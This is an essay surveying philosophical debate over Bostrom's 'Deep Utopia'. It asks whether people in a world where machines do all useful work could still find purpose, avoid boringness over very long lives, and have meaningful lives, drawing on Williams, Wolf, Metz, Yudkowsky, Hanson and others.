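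Danaher thinks that people might have a duty to leave useful work to machines. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving and put other people at risk. The same could apply to surgery or medical research if machines did them better, because patients would get worse treatment just so that somebody else could feel useful.

Hammerton thinks that some people would be fully satisfied by pleasure, beauty and AI-designed challenges, but that others would still feel "the sting of the purpose problem". Danaher's triviality condition can only make that feeling worse for them. Danaher and Bostrom still have some common ground, because Danaher expects people to divide their time between games and their families and friends, who are also the source of many of the natural purposes Bostrom identifies.

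### Whether it matters why a purpose exists

Alexander calls Bostrom's two-person solution "a little gimmicky". In his version, A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest, using technology to become sad enough if necessary. B then has to climb the mountain to save A from misery. A agrees because A also wants to make a difference, and can do so by giving B a purpose.

B's purpose isn't fake just because A created it deliberately. People often create real needs in order to give someone a purpose. A widower might get a dog so that he has to get up in the morning. The dog is hungry at seven o'clock whatever his motives were, and if nobody else is there to feed it, he has as good a reason to get up as any other dog owner.

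The trouble with the pledge is that if B cares about A, B can help much more easily by asking A to take it back. A would stop being sad, and the only loss would be B's reason to climb. The wedding speech is different because even if the bride could stop wanting to hear her friend's own words, she would then care less about her friend, which would be a loss to both of them.

So a created purpose is weaker than a found one if people could cancel the need behind it and lose nothing but the purpose. If they would lose something else of value, it doesn't much matter how the need arose. The grandmother's wish does well by this standard, because her descendants would lose part of their connection to her if they ignored it. The zone without rescue does badly because, although the danger is real, someone could remove it at any moment and the climbers would lose only the difficulty they came for.

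Some purposes also get stronger over time. Alexander suggests that a sporting competition your community cares about, such as the World Cup, would be a more natural version of the two-person case. A football club may start with a few people who want a game on Saturdays. A hundred years later, half the town goes to the matches, and a fan who stopped caring would lose the songs, the friends and the afternoons with her father. The players' aim was artificial at first, but they now have good reasons to try to win that don't depend on wanting a purpose. A solved world would have plenty of time for new traditions to develop like this, although no one could create one on demand for a friend who lacked purpose.

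Even the purposes that do well by this standard are mostly small. Alexander doubts that anyone in a deep utopia could make an interesting and unique contribution that directly affected the lives of many living people. He adds that most of us don't do that now, and are "just sort of getting by". That is some comfort to most of us, but less to a doctor who used to save lives and now has only smaller purposes, such as writing a wedding speech.

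## Whether a very long, easy life stays interesting

People in a solved world might live ten thousand years or much longer, since machines would have ended ageing and disease. Someone who gave one wedding speech every ten years would give a thousand of them in that time. A small purpose that fills a weekend well today might seem stale by the thousandth time, and so might a walk or a symphony.

Anyone with autopotency could easily remove the feeling of boredom, and *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) mentions David Pearce's expectation that technology will make boredom "neurochemically impossible". But a life can be dull without boring the person who lives it. The man who took a pill to love staring at his wall is never bored, yet few people would call his life interesting. According to Chace, Bostrom's point is that utopians could abolish boredom but not boringness. Bostrom calls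 the opposite of boringness "interestingness", the value of being objectively worth attention.

People who think only feelings matter can stop worrying at this point, but everyone else still has to ask whether the world contains enough worth paying attention to for thousands of years.

### Bernard Williams and the Makropulos case

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that no human life could stay worth living for ever. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a singer called Elina Makropulos, whose father, a court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years, and nothing gives her any joy. She says "In the end it is the same, singing and silence", refuses another dose and dies.

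Williams thought everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. He distinguished two kinds of desire, which Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) explain in *Immortality and Boredom*. A conditional desire is for something you want if you go on living. You might want painkillers for as long as you are alive, for example, without wanting to be alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to bring up your child, gives you a reason to go on living. Williams held that an immortal would eventually run out of categorical desires.

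Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs the argument in detail. Its core is roughly this:

1. A person can exhaust any particular categorical desire in a finite time.
2. There are only finitely many categorical desires that a person could pursue.
3. So an immortal who pursues them all will run out of them.
4. Someone without categorical desires becomes permanently and intolerably bored, and has no reason to live.

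Gorman reads this boredom as an emotional response to having nothing left to pursue. A pill could remove the boredom without giving Elina anything to pursue, so it would not solve her problem.

Williams also rejected the idea that she could escape by acquiring new desires, perhaps by becoming a different sort of person every few centuries. He thought an endless life was worth wanting only if the person living it was really you and it offered something to the desires you have now. You run out of things to do if your character stays fixed, but if it changes enough to keep supplying new desires, the life stops being yours, or at least stops being one you have any reason to want today.

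### Growing up and carrying on

The second half of this dilemma looks weaker than the first. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) points out that toddlers have good reason to live into adulthood, even though they will then care about things they would never consider now. The philosopher Aaron Smuts, whom Gorman discusses, similarly describes a life of overlapping desires, with new ones arriving as old ones fade, which is how most of us already live.

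Over 80,000 years the overlaps could connect you to somebody with whom you have nothing in common. You might have little reason to care about that distant person, but you can want to live another year without caring about them. The person you will be next year will be very like you and will probably want another year too.

It also matters whether people can choose to stop living. Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a strong objection to inescapable immortality, but a much weaker one to a long life that people can choose to renew or end, as Elina could every three hundred years with her elixir.

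### Do we run out of things to do?

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin dispute the first half of the dilemma. They find it implausible that three hundred years would exhaust anybody's interests, and they deny that interests must run out at all. They distinguish self-exhausting pleasures, which people want only once or a few times, from repeatable ones. They quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a blog that summarises an earlier paper by Fischer, adds that people have to space repeatable pleasures out, because someone who ate the same excellent dinner four times a day would soon be sick of it.

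They also suspect that pessimists imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. But people keep writing novels, and a reader who returns to an old one after a century of experience may find something new in it. We also don't make friends to extract information from them. It would be very odd to say that you'd had many friends and had now got everything you could out of friendship.

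The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom they quote, has a better version of the worry. He imagines someone saying, after a million years of mathematics, "here's a math problem I haven't solved before, but so what?" The problem is new, but it can't hold their attention. Similarly, a pack of cards has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders, far more than anyone could ever deal, but few people would enjoy looking through them. So having endlessly many different things to do doesn't guarantee that they will stay interesting.

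Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that mathematics might be more like food or sex, which people enjoy for the experience itself. This is plausible for some mathematicians. Their examples of friendship, music and water would also still apply in Bostrom's world, but several others would not. They suggest that immortals could always look for cures for new diseases, and could still apply science to economic and environmental problems even after learning all its fundamental truths, but in a solved world machines would already have done both.

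Another worry is that people with endless time would never get round to anything. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people immune to ageing and disease could still die in accidents. They cite an estimate that such people would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. This answer, too, is less convincing in a world where tiny robots catch anyone who falls. But people would still have deadlines other than death. If your friend is getting married on Saturday, you need to finish the speech by then, however long you both expect to live.

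### Tea and kaleidoscopes

Bostrom takes the possibility of running out more seriously than Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin do, at least for the most profound things. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander says that Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust great art. AI could produce new works faster than anyone could enjoy them, but the possibilities for great art might themselves run out. So might the deep truths that a human mind can grasp.

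Many pleasures don't depend on depth. Bostrom allows that a few decades of study might use up the interest a person can get from Shakespeare, but he suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier. Tea never provides the intense value of an epiphany about human nature, but you can keep enjoying it.

This is a good answer to the fear that a long life must become worthless, but a weaker one to the fear that it must become dull, because Bostrom says tea renews enjoyment rather than interestingness. Alexander pictures a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with Jane Austen by the fire. His days aren't fascinating, but he is probably quite happy, and it's not obvious that he needs fascination too.

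Bostrom also thinks that how interesting a life is depends on the scale at which you look at it. According to ToSummarise's *New Book Summary*, one person's ability to add anything interesting seems extremely small at the largest scale, but this doesn't matter at smaller scales. A first kiss is unoriginal, but that doesn't make it less absorbing for the two people involved. Most of us already live unoriginal lives on a planet with billions of people. Our lives would seem even less original in a solved world with a vastly larger population, but a first kiss would be just as absorbing.

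Bostrom says that a life that had reached a state where no further growth was possible "could be like a living kaleidoscope", with patterns that keep changing within fixed rules and limits, rather than an everlasting rut. It would always be the same at one level but endlessly new at others.

Football is a better example for this argument than a real kaleidoscope. Its rules and pitch have hardly changed in a hundred years, yet people who have watched a thousand matches still want to see the next one. Most people put a kaleidoscope down after a few minutes, because although the patterns don't repeat, you soon know what sort of thing to expect. Bounded variety can hold people's attention for a lifetime, at least when they care about what happens, but nobody has tested it for longer.

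A utopian life might be a good one to live even if it would make a tedious novel. According to ToSummarise, Bostrom thinks we want good lives rather than dramatic stories. People enjoy reading about shipwrecks they would not want to be in. Alexander's demand for stories set in utopia is partly a test of whether outsiders can recognise such lives as good, and a good life could fail that test just because it lacks trouble.

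### A toy model of novelty

Bostrom jokes that his lectures will probably interest his students less than the colourful toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Almost everything is new to a baby, so if novelty is what makes life interesting, perhaps life has been getting duller since infancy.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on how we measure novelty. This illustration is not Bostrom's. Suppose the first year of life adds one unit of novelty, the second adds half a unit, the third adds a third of a unit, and the *n*th year adds 1/*n*. We can compare this with a measure on which every year adds the same amount, and another on which each year adds 5% less than the one before.

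| What each year adds | Total for 80 years | Total for 80,000 years | Long life compared with short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*n* in the *n*th year | 5.0 | 11.9 | 2.4 times |
| 1 every year | 80 | 80,000 | 1,000 times |
| 5% less than the year before | 19.7 | 20.0 | 1.02 times |

On the 1/*n* measure, a life a thousand times longer than an ordinary 80-year one has only about 2.4 times the novelty. Getting twice the novelty of an ordinary life would take about 11,500 years. You would never run out, because the total keeps growing, but an average year of the longer life would have only about 1/400 as much novelty as an average year of the ordinary one. The longer life is better if you care about total novelty, but far worse if you care about how interesting a typical year is.

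This year's cups of tea are worth as much as last year's, so the equal measure suits them. The 5% measure fits Williams's view, because it implies that a person has had nearly all the available novelty by the age of 80.

We can calculate what each measure implies, but this doesn't settle which one is right. On the 1/*n* measure, a baby's first year contains as much novelty as all the years from the 30th to the 80th. Anyone who thinks those fifty-one years are much more interesting than the first must think that something besides this kind of novelty makes life interesting. Bostrom suggests one candidate when he tells his students that, although they no longer progress as rapidly in percentage terms, operating at a more sophisticated level may compensate for this. He also thinks that people who miss childhood may miss play, protection and freedom from bills, rather than the speed at which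 they learned.

After reading Bostrom's many pages on this subject, Peter McCluskey, who wrote the Bayesian Investor review, was convinced that he was confused about what kind of interestingness he valued. His reaction seems reasonable, because total novelty, novelty per year and depth of understanding go together well enough in a life of 80 years that hardly anyone has had to choose between them. McCluskey also expects that his feelings about needing a purpose would change a great deal if he lived for millions of years. His feelings about needing novelty might change too, so a measure of interestingness chosen today could be the wrong one for most of his life.

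### Peer and the table legs

In a plastic world, people could change their standards on purpose. Alexander reports Bostrom's suggestion that whenever we ran out of art, we could slightly change what we find interesting, so that we noticed ever finer differences. People already do this to a modest degree. A beginner thinks all string quartets sound alike, but after ten years of listening she can tell apart two recordings of the same quartet.

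Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes the idea much further. Peer, who lives in a virtual world he completely controls, has changed himself so that he keeps acquiring new passions. According to The Economist, he has advanced higher mathematics and written operas, and now prefers to think about table legs. In a passage that Yudkowsky (2008) quotes in *Complex Novelty*, Peer has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Software that manages his mind imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals, and the next is overdue. Bostrom's birthday cup of tea is number 162,330, one more than Peer's count, presumably as a joke for readers of Egan.

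Chace reports that Bostrom uses Peer as an example of someone who isn't at all bored but whose life is profoundly boring. This seems right about the months Peer spends in the workshop. But over a thousand years, his life includes new results in group theory, several operas and a warehouse of furniture parts, which is more variety than most people's lives contain. If interestingness depends on the length of time considered, his life might be interesting over a century even though it is dull in any one week.

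I suspect many readers would still feel uneasy about him, and variety may not be the reason.

Peer's enthusiasm doesn't respond to anything special about table legs, since the software could have given him any other passion and he would have been just as satisfied. The listener who learns to tell two recordings apart, by contrast, has discovered a difference that already existed, and she can explain why she prefers one of them.

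Noticing real differences isn't enough either. No two table legs are the same under a microscope, and Peer could give himself a passion for the grain of each one. His discoveries would be true and subtle, but they would be about something that hardly matters. Bostrom's finer gradations could keep art interesting for a long time, but the differences might eventually become too small to be worth anyone's attention. It is hard to say when that would happen, especially since people who don't listen to quartets may think the differences that quartet lovers hear are already too small.

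The Economist says how long people would be happy moving from one passion to another, as Peer does, is an open question. His technology could keep them happy doing it for ever. Williams would ask whether a man who receives his deepest desires at random is still the same person when his vocation changes.

### Fun theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, asked many of the same questions fifteen years before *Deep Utopia* in a series of essays on what he called fun theory. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page defines it as the study of how to design for fun in a future society and lists questions such as "Will we ever run out of fun?"

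In "Complex Novelty", Yudkowsky argues that learning is fun but uses up fun, because you can't have the same insight twice. The faster you generalise, the sooner different challenges start to look the same. A child can enjoy noughts and crosses for weeks, while an adult sees that the games are all essentially the same. But a more intelligent mind can also have insights that were previously out of reach, and humans have far more kinds of fun available than chimpanzees do. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that people who live a very long time may need to keep getting more intelligent, fast enough to keep up with their accumulating experience.

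The toy model assumes that a person's capacities stay the same for all 80,000 years. If they kept growing, a later year could add more novelty than an earlier one. But growth can't continue forever if physics limits how large a mind can get, and Bostrom's kaleidoscope is meant for people who have reached such a limit.

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky treats boredom as a subtle and valuable part of what humans care about. He argues that we shouldn't get bored with very high-level things, such as valuing sentient minds, or very low-level things, such as breathing, but should look for novelty in between. Something counts as new if we can learn something from it that our earlier insights don't cover, so changing the colours in a video game doesn't make it a new game.

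This helps explain why tea seems a better way to spend eternity than table legs. Most people treat a cup of tea rather like breathing, as a small part of the day that nobody expects to be original. Making table legs is Peer's whole occupation, and by the 162,330th he has nothing left to learn. A utopian who did nothing but drink tea all day would be in much the same position.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy try to make fun theory more precise by defining fun as a function of a mind and a piece of information, so the same painting can be fun for one person and not for another. They distinguish novelty fun, which comes from information that is new to you, from process fun, which comes from how you work through information, even if you have met it before. For example, Euler could enjoy finding a different proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, even though he knew Euclid had proved it about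 two thousand years earlier. Ziesche and Yampolskiy argue that the supply of possible knowledge is infinite, but admit they can't prove that the supply of fun is.

They also note that forgetting can make an old film enjoyable again, but that more sophisticated minds would probably have nearly perfect memories. People might therefore have to choose between remembering everything and enjoying things afresh. Bostrom's idea of saving some mysteries for later postpones this choice.

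Yudkowsky's remedy brings back the second half of Williams's dilemma, since people who keep growing to stay interested may eventually have little in common with who they were at the start. The problem is more serious the faster they change. Someone who doubled their intelligence every week might lose their friends, tastes and sense of humour within a year, but if the same growth took a thousand years, they could keep reading the same novels with the same friends and find a little more in them each time.

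## Whether life without useful work can have meaning

People in a solved world could stay happy, busy and interested for thousands of years, and some would still ask whether their lives meant anything. Technology could immediately give them the feeling of meaning, but Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten review that some people would call this cheating. He doesn't think we'd have a full utopia until those people were satisfied too.

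### How meaning differs from happiness and purpose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), people have used the phrase "the meaning of life" for only about 250 years, although Ecclesiastes called life futile long before that.

People can be happy without meaning. One reader of *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 essay by the University of Texas philosopher Lederman, commented that after four years of retirement they wanted "just low-key entertainment" rather than meaning, and were happy with it. Pursuing meaning can also make people less happy. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) describes spending a depressing hour in a cramped hospital room visiting her brother. She goes because she loves him, not out of duty or because she thinks the visit is good for her, and she thinks acting on such "reasons of love" is a large part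 of what gives lives meaning.

Purpose also differs from meaning. A prisoner who resolves to count every brick in his cell has a purpose until he finishes, but few people would say that the counting gives his life meaning. Metz (2015), in *Précis of Meaning in Life*, suggests that philosophers use "meaning" for several related ideas, including having a purpose, connecting with something beyond yourself, deserving admiration and having a life that makes a good story. So even if the purpose argument showed that nobody in a solved world would have a purpose, their lives might still have meaning of another kind.

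### Susan Wolf and the happy Sisyphus

Wolf builds her account from two common pieces of advice, to find your passion and to be part of something larger than yourself. She thinks each is incomplete.

Wolf uses the myth of Sisyphus to show what is wrong with just following your passion. The gods condemned Sisyphus to push a stone uphill forever, and each time it rolled back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this would give Sisyphus an excellent life. Wolf disagrees, because nothing ever comes of his efforts. She can think of only two ways the substance could work, and she thinks either would leave him worse off in at least one respect. It might make him see something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or it might dull his mind so that he no longer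 notices the futility.

In a plastic world, anybody could take a drug that made them love a pointless task. Wolf considers two ways such a drug might work, by dulling the mind or by creating false beliefs, but she may have missed a third. Egan's character Peer loves making table legs, yet he is brilliant and has no false beliefs about them. If his life lacks meaning, the reason must be that table legs don't deserve so much love.

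The advice to join something larger than yourself isn't enough either. Suppose that, unknown to Sisyphus, his stone frightens off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. His life now does some good, but he doesn't care about it, and Wolf doubts that this makes his life more meaningful. She concludes that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", that is, when someone loves something worth loving. That thing doesn't have to be large. Caring for one frail parent, philosophy and basketball all count, but smoking pot all day and solving endless sudokus don't.

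Wolf also requires the person to actively affirm the valuable thing, for example by creating, protecting, promoting or honouring it. She says that "mere passive recognition" of its value isn't enough. In the 2010 book based on her lectures, she says that a person must be "able to do something about it or with it", which Stephen Macedo summarises in his introduction as "active, productive engagement".

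A lot depends on what "productive" means. If it means bringing about good results, machines will nearly always do it better. But a person can honour something without being useful. A woman who sings Bach in a choir every week honours the music, even if a machine could sing it perfectly.

### Thaddeus Metz and the conditions of life

Metz's more theoretical account, which he calls the fundamentality theory, holds roughly that a life is meaningful insofar as the person uses reason in a robust and sophisticated way and directs it towards basic conditions of human existence. A condition is basic if it explains much else about human life. For example, gravity and light explain a lot about our environment, communication and labour about how our species developed, and a person's character about how they live. Einstein's work on space and time would presumably count as very meaningful.

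Metz wants the theory to explain why morality, knowledge and art all seem to make lives meaningful. According to a review of his 2013 book, also titled *Meaning in Life*, he regards certain states of affairs as meaningful "in themselves", whatever anyone's attitude to them. On this view, an injection that changed only Sisyphus's attitude would not make his life meaningful, and the same would be true for a utopian.

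### Does a meaningful life have to produce value?

According to Hammerton, Bostrom interprets Metz's theory as saying that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. On this reading, if machines make all human effort redundant, people can no longer produce value, so their lives lack one crucial ingredient of meaning.

This argument has two premises, that a meaningful life has to produce value and that nobody in a solved world could produce any. The second premise is probably too strong. Bostrom's natural purposes, such as writing a friend's wedding speech yourself, are exceptions, though mostly small ones.

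Bostrom challenges the first premise. He suggests that people could orient themselves towards the good just by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around them. They would have better opportunities to do this in a deep utopia than we have now. He asks why that wouldn't be enough to make their lives meaningful.

Metz's summary gives this reply some support. He writes that people sometimes find great meaning by discovering or learning about the fundamental conditions of life, by protecting them, or by "expressing respect for or appreciation of them". Machines would take over the discovering and protecting, but people could still learn and appreciate. Bostrom may therefore have conceded more than Metz's theory requires. But Metz requires a sophisticated use of reason, so idly feeling grateful for these conditions probably wouldn't count.

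A natural objection is that admiring good things is a poor substitute for doing them. A lawyer who spends her life freeing innocent prisoners surely has a more meaningful life than a man who admires her from his armchair. But part of the man's failing is that he could have helped and didn't. In a solved world there would be no innocent prisoners, so someone who loved justice and did nothing about it wouldn't be neglecting anybody. The example therefore doesn't show that appreciation is worth little when nothing needs doing, though it does suggest that the lawyer's life has something no utopian's life could have.

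### Bostrom's own theory

Bostrom goes on to develop a theory of his own, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". A reader's review on Goodreads gives the definition from Bostrom's book. A purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if:

- the purpose is encompassing for that person;
- the person has strong reason to embrace it;
- the reason comes from "a context of justification that is external to" the person's "mundane existence".

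The definition of meaning applies to one particular person's life, so different people can have different meanings. Bostrom jokes that asking someone for the meaning of life is like asking them to recommend a shoe size. But people can't pick any meaning they like, because they need a strong reason to embrace it.

An **encompassing** purpose takes up much of a person's time and energy. Bringing up several children could qualify, but giving a wedding speech takes too little of either. Someone with a dozen absorbing hobbies might still have no encompassing purpose.

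Bostrom requires the purpose to be **transcendental**, so the reason for it has to come from beyond the person's ordinary life. Serving God or the truth meets this condition, but collecting stamps because you enjoy it doesn't. Bostrom's wording doesn't mention God, and Metz argues that a life can have meaning without God. He notes that many people who think meaning depends on God or a soul claim to know that some lives are meaningful, but don't claim to know that God or souls exist.

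According to Hammerton, the theory allows a person's life to be meaningful because they virtuously love and appreciate the good, even if they produce none. So "purpose" has to include devotion to something, which a person can keep up without having anything to complete. That is broader than the purpose Bostrom described to Greenberg, which involved working at something for some time. A critic could say that he finds meaning in utopia partly by using the word "purpose" too broadly.

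The happy Sisyphus's life clearly lacks meaning under this theory. Rolling his stone fills his days, but he has no strong reason to do it, and his only reason is his own enjoyment.

### Three lives in a solved world

On this theory, how meaningful life would be in a solved world depends on what people do there. The three lives that follow are not Bostrom's examples.

A contemplative might spend her life trying to understand why anything exists, with the help of arguments that machines found centuries earlier. It doesn't matter much that she isn't the first. Lederman imagines learning that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We wouldn't think Fleming's life had been worse, because he was still the one who relieved human suffering. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, and he thinks some kinds of understanding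 are good in themselves, no matter who reaches them first.

The contemplative's purpose fills her days, and she has good reason to pursue it that comes from outside her daily life. She also meets Wolf's condition, because weighing arguments for yourself is an activity. Her position is weaker if a machine can install the understanding overnight, because then she can only appreciate what she knows. She may also never understand what she contemplates. Lederman fears that the work of superintelligent machines will be as alien to us as ours is to a cockroach, and it's hard to love something you can't follow. Enhancing her mind might solve this, if she is willing to change that much.

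A champion chess player also has an encompassing purpose, but it's less clear that her reasons come from outside her own life. They don't if she plays because she enjoys it or needs something to do. Wolf counts basketball because its value doesn't depend on whether a given player likes it, and someone who plays chess for the beauty of the game could say the same. But many champions want above all to be the best. Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, lost to a Google program in 2016 and later retired, explaining that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He could still play human opponents and enjoy beautiful games, but if he had played mainly to be unbeatable, he no longer had that reason.

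The third life, devoted to a family tradition, could be set in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where Lederman's wife grew up. Its villages have their own dialects, with different words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge, and some of the words began as one family's jokes. Hardly any young people speak these dialects. Suppose a man makes the porridge every autumn and teaches his grandchildren the old words because his grandmother wanted the family to keep them. Her wish gives him a reason to carry on the tradition himself, and no machine can do that in his place.

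But something he does a few mornings a year is not encompassing. If he spoke the dialect every day and raised his children in it, it might shape his whole life, but he would also need a stronger reason to do it. Lederman says that even the old people of the valley don't want to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal. They can reasonably grieve for the dialect without thinking that anyone should devote a life to saving it.

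By this standard, the theory fits the lives of monks and scholars better than most other lives. Someone with a decent job, a happy marriage and a garden may not have one encompassing purpose today, and we don't usually call that life meaningless. Metz doesn't have to call it meaningless either, because he thinks parts of a life, such as a single project, can have meaning as well as the whole. On his view, the man in Val Camonica could find some meaning in his porridge even if it isn't the meaning of his life.

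### Hammerton's objections

Hammerton doesn't find the theory groundbreaking, but he thinks it deserves consideration alongside its rivals. He objects that Bostrom never systematically defends it against them. Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows highly meaningful lives in utopia. But somebody who thinks that a meaningful life has to meet other people's needs will reach the opposite conclusion, and Bostrom gives them little reason to change their mind. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a reviewer who complains that the book leaves the question of meaning unanswered "with an abrupt oops, out of time on page 427".

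Hammerton also objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure or beauty against meaning. This matters because the method of weighing can change which life comes out better. Suppose an ordinary life today has 5 units of pleasure and 5 of meaning, while a life in utopia has 50 units of pleasure and no meaning. If we add the two goods, the utopian life scores higher, by 50 to 10. If we multiply them, because we think pleasure is worth nothing in a meaningless life, today's life scores higher, by 25 to 0. But if the utopian life had just one unit of meaning, it would score higher even when we multiply, by 50 to 25.

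So the two objections are connected. Whether a life spent loving and appreciating the good has a little meaning or none makes an enormous difference for someone who multiplies but hardly any for someone who adds, and it is the point on which Bostrom's theory most needs a defence. Hammerton allows that Bostrom may not have intended to go deeply into the technical side of value theory. But without some method of weighing, it's easy to make the mistake that the Blog of the APA's *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics* (2025) calls complacency, which is assuming that efficiency or enjoyment always outweighs meaning.

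### Philosophers who think work is essential

Agatonović (2025) rejects Bostrom's assumption that life could still have meaning without work. He argues that meaning and values in human life are "intrinsically tied to work", through which people have traditionally realised themselves, and that Bostrom overlooks this in his thought experiment of a solved world. He also warns that humanity could become enslaved by its own ideas in a world dominated by autonomous machines.

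The young Karl Marx gave one of the best-known arguments for a view like this. As Lederman explains it, Marx thought that by producing things that others need, we come to recognise other people in ourselves, and only then fully realise our human nature. On this view, we could not fully realise our nature if nobody needed anything from us.

The strength of this objection depends on what counts as work. If work means paid employment, the objection looks weak, since most retired people don't become less satisfied with their lives. If work means any effort to make or do something worthwhile, the objection is more plausible, but people in utopia could still work in that sense, for example by building a house for a sister, even a crooked one. The objection is strongest if work means effort that other people need, because that kind of work would largely disappear. But its defenders then have to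 explain why being needed matters so much more than being loved.

O'Brien (2025), in *All Play and No Work?*, worries that work people value for its own sake, such as research and art, might become pointless for them to do if AI can do it more efficiently. He rejects the assumption that such work is safe from automation because people don't do it just for the results. He thinks its loss would be a harder problem to solve than the loss of work that is only a means to an end. The mathematicians' distress in 2026 suggests that he is right to worry.

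Cordasco and Véliz (2025) argue in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* that governments couldn't protect people's self-esteem by reserving some jobs for them, because the workers would know that they were contributing only because of a policy. For example, a bus driver whose bus could drive itself would probably feel this. Cordasco and Véliz deny that self-esteem has to come from useful work, and suggest play and the pursuit of excellence alongside machines as alternatives.

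### Can other goods make up for the loss?

Lederman thinks that service, or work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself, and he accepts that a post-instrumental world would lose it. But he rejects the claim that nothing could compensate for this loss. He argues that most work is worse than its defenders remember, and that a life full of friends, family and undreamt-of works of art could be better overall. He also thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because you would lose the chance to be a hero.

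He still feels dread. His parents brought him up to admire people who meet real needs, and he doubts he could be proud of a life devoted to games and art, however good it was. But he treats this as personal grief, like the grief of old people in Val Camonica, rather than as evidence that the future would be worse. In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, Knell and Rüther (2024) similarly argue that a life without paid work loses specific sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough.

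Scripter (2026) argues in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that activities get their meaning partly from a person's history, so some losses can't be made up even when there are plenty of alternatives. A translator who has spent thirty years on Hungarian poetry may come to enjoy a pottery class, and it may even be a better way to spend her time, but it won't replace what the poems meant to her. Scripter limits his argument to the period when many people have lost their work and society hasn't yet adjusted. Somebody born after that period would never have built a life around translation, so his argument is little reason to think that their life would lack meaning.

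### David Chapman's reply

The writer David Chapman (2026) supposes in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* that superintelligent AI brings about a "eucatastrophe", a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. He rejects the idea that proper meaning has to be transcendent, objective or cosmic. He thinks nobody has that kind of meaning now, so nobody could lose it. "Meaning is only ever right here and right now", he writes, and he thinks people see the meanings they already have more clearly once they stop searching for better ones. This conflicts with Bostrom's requirement that the reason for a purpose should come from outside a person's mundane existence.

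Chapman also says that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many others enjoy their coworkers' company but find the work itself tiresome. He suggests that after the eucatastrophe, people could keep the company without the tedium in "a greatly improved version of village life". He may be right about how most jobs feel, but polling suggests that many people would expect to miss theirs.

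Chapman is less convincing about hope. Some people fear that if AI satisfied all our desires, we would have nothing to look forward to. He replies that this may be a good thing, because hope devalues the present. Hope does that for some people, but a family looking forward to a wedding can also enjoy planning it.

Chapman gives a good reason not to judge utopian lives by an ideal of cosmic significance that hardly any present life meets. He observes that particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. But the happy Sisyphus also lives entirely in the present, and loves every minute of it. Anyone who thinks Sisyphus's life is missing something needs a standard besides Sisyphus's own experience, though it could be as modest as Wolf's requirement that what he loves be worth loving.

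## Objections to the assumptions behind a solved world

Chapman's eucatastrophe and Bostrom's solved world both begin after everything important has gone right. Several critics doubt that this could happen in the way Bostrom supposes, or think the people who benefited would be nothing like us.

If these objections are correct, the book fails as a forecast, but it could still work as a thought experiment. Nobody knows how to build Nozick's experience machine, and that doesn't matter because he only wanted to find out what we care about. However, a thought experiment fails if its situation makes no sense, is too strange for anyone to judge, or leaves out something that would change our verdict. Bostrom also hopes that people will read his book before they decide what to do with superintelligence, so it matters to him whether its lessons apply to a future that could happen.

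### Whose values the book serves

The economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom asks what the future would offer people much like himself, by which Hanson means left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. Many people today, and most in past civilisations, have wanted other things; Hanson's examples are honour, the pleasure of hearing defeated enemies lament, and descendants as numerous as the stars. He thinks such people would find little in the book about how to get what they want.

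These three wishes would fare differently in a solved world. Honour could partly survive, since people could still keep difficult promises, though they would have less danger to face bravely. Not everyone could be a conqueror, just as not everyone can own the largest yacht, because conquest requires someone else to lose. A warlord could fight simulated characters that aren't conscious, but if he wants real enemies to suffer, his wish would have to go unmet in a good utopia.

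The wish for descendants is more awkward, because it seems harmless. Smith reports that Bostrom thinks the human population would need transnational control, since land is finite. In an earlier essay, Bostrom wrote that even rapid space colonisation couldn't keep up with "a free-breeding population of uploads", meaning minds copied onto computers. Simple arithmetic supports him. A population that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 70 years. Spaceships can't travel faster than light, so the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of the time. Between the 700th year and the 7,000th, that volume would grow a thousandfold, while the population would grow by a factor of more than 10<sup>27</sup>. (A comment on Hanson's review points out that only about 5,000 stars are visible at night, so matching those would be quite achievable.)

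Hanson is right that a solved world isn't neutral between values, because it favours people whose wishes are compatible with everyone else's. The thought experiment shows this even if we don't believe the forecast.

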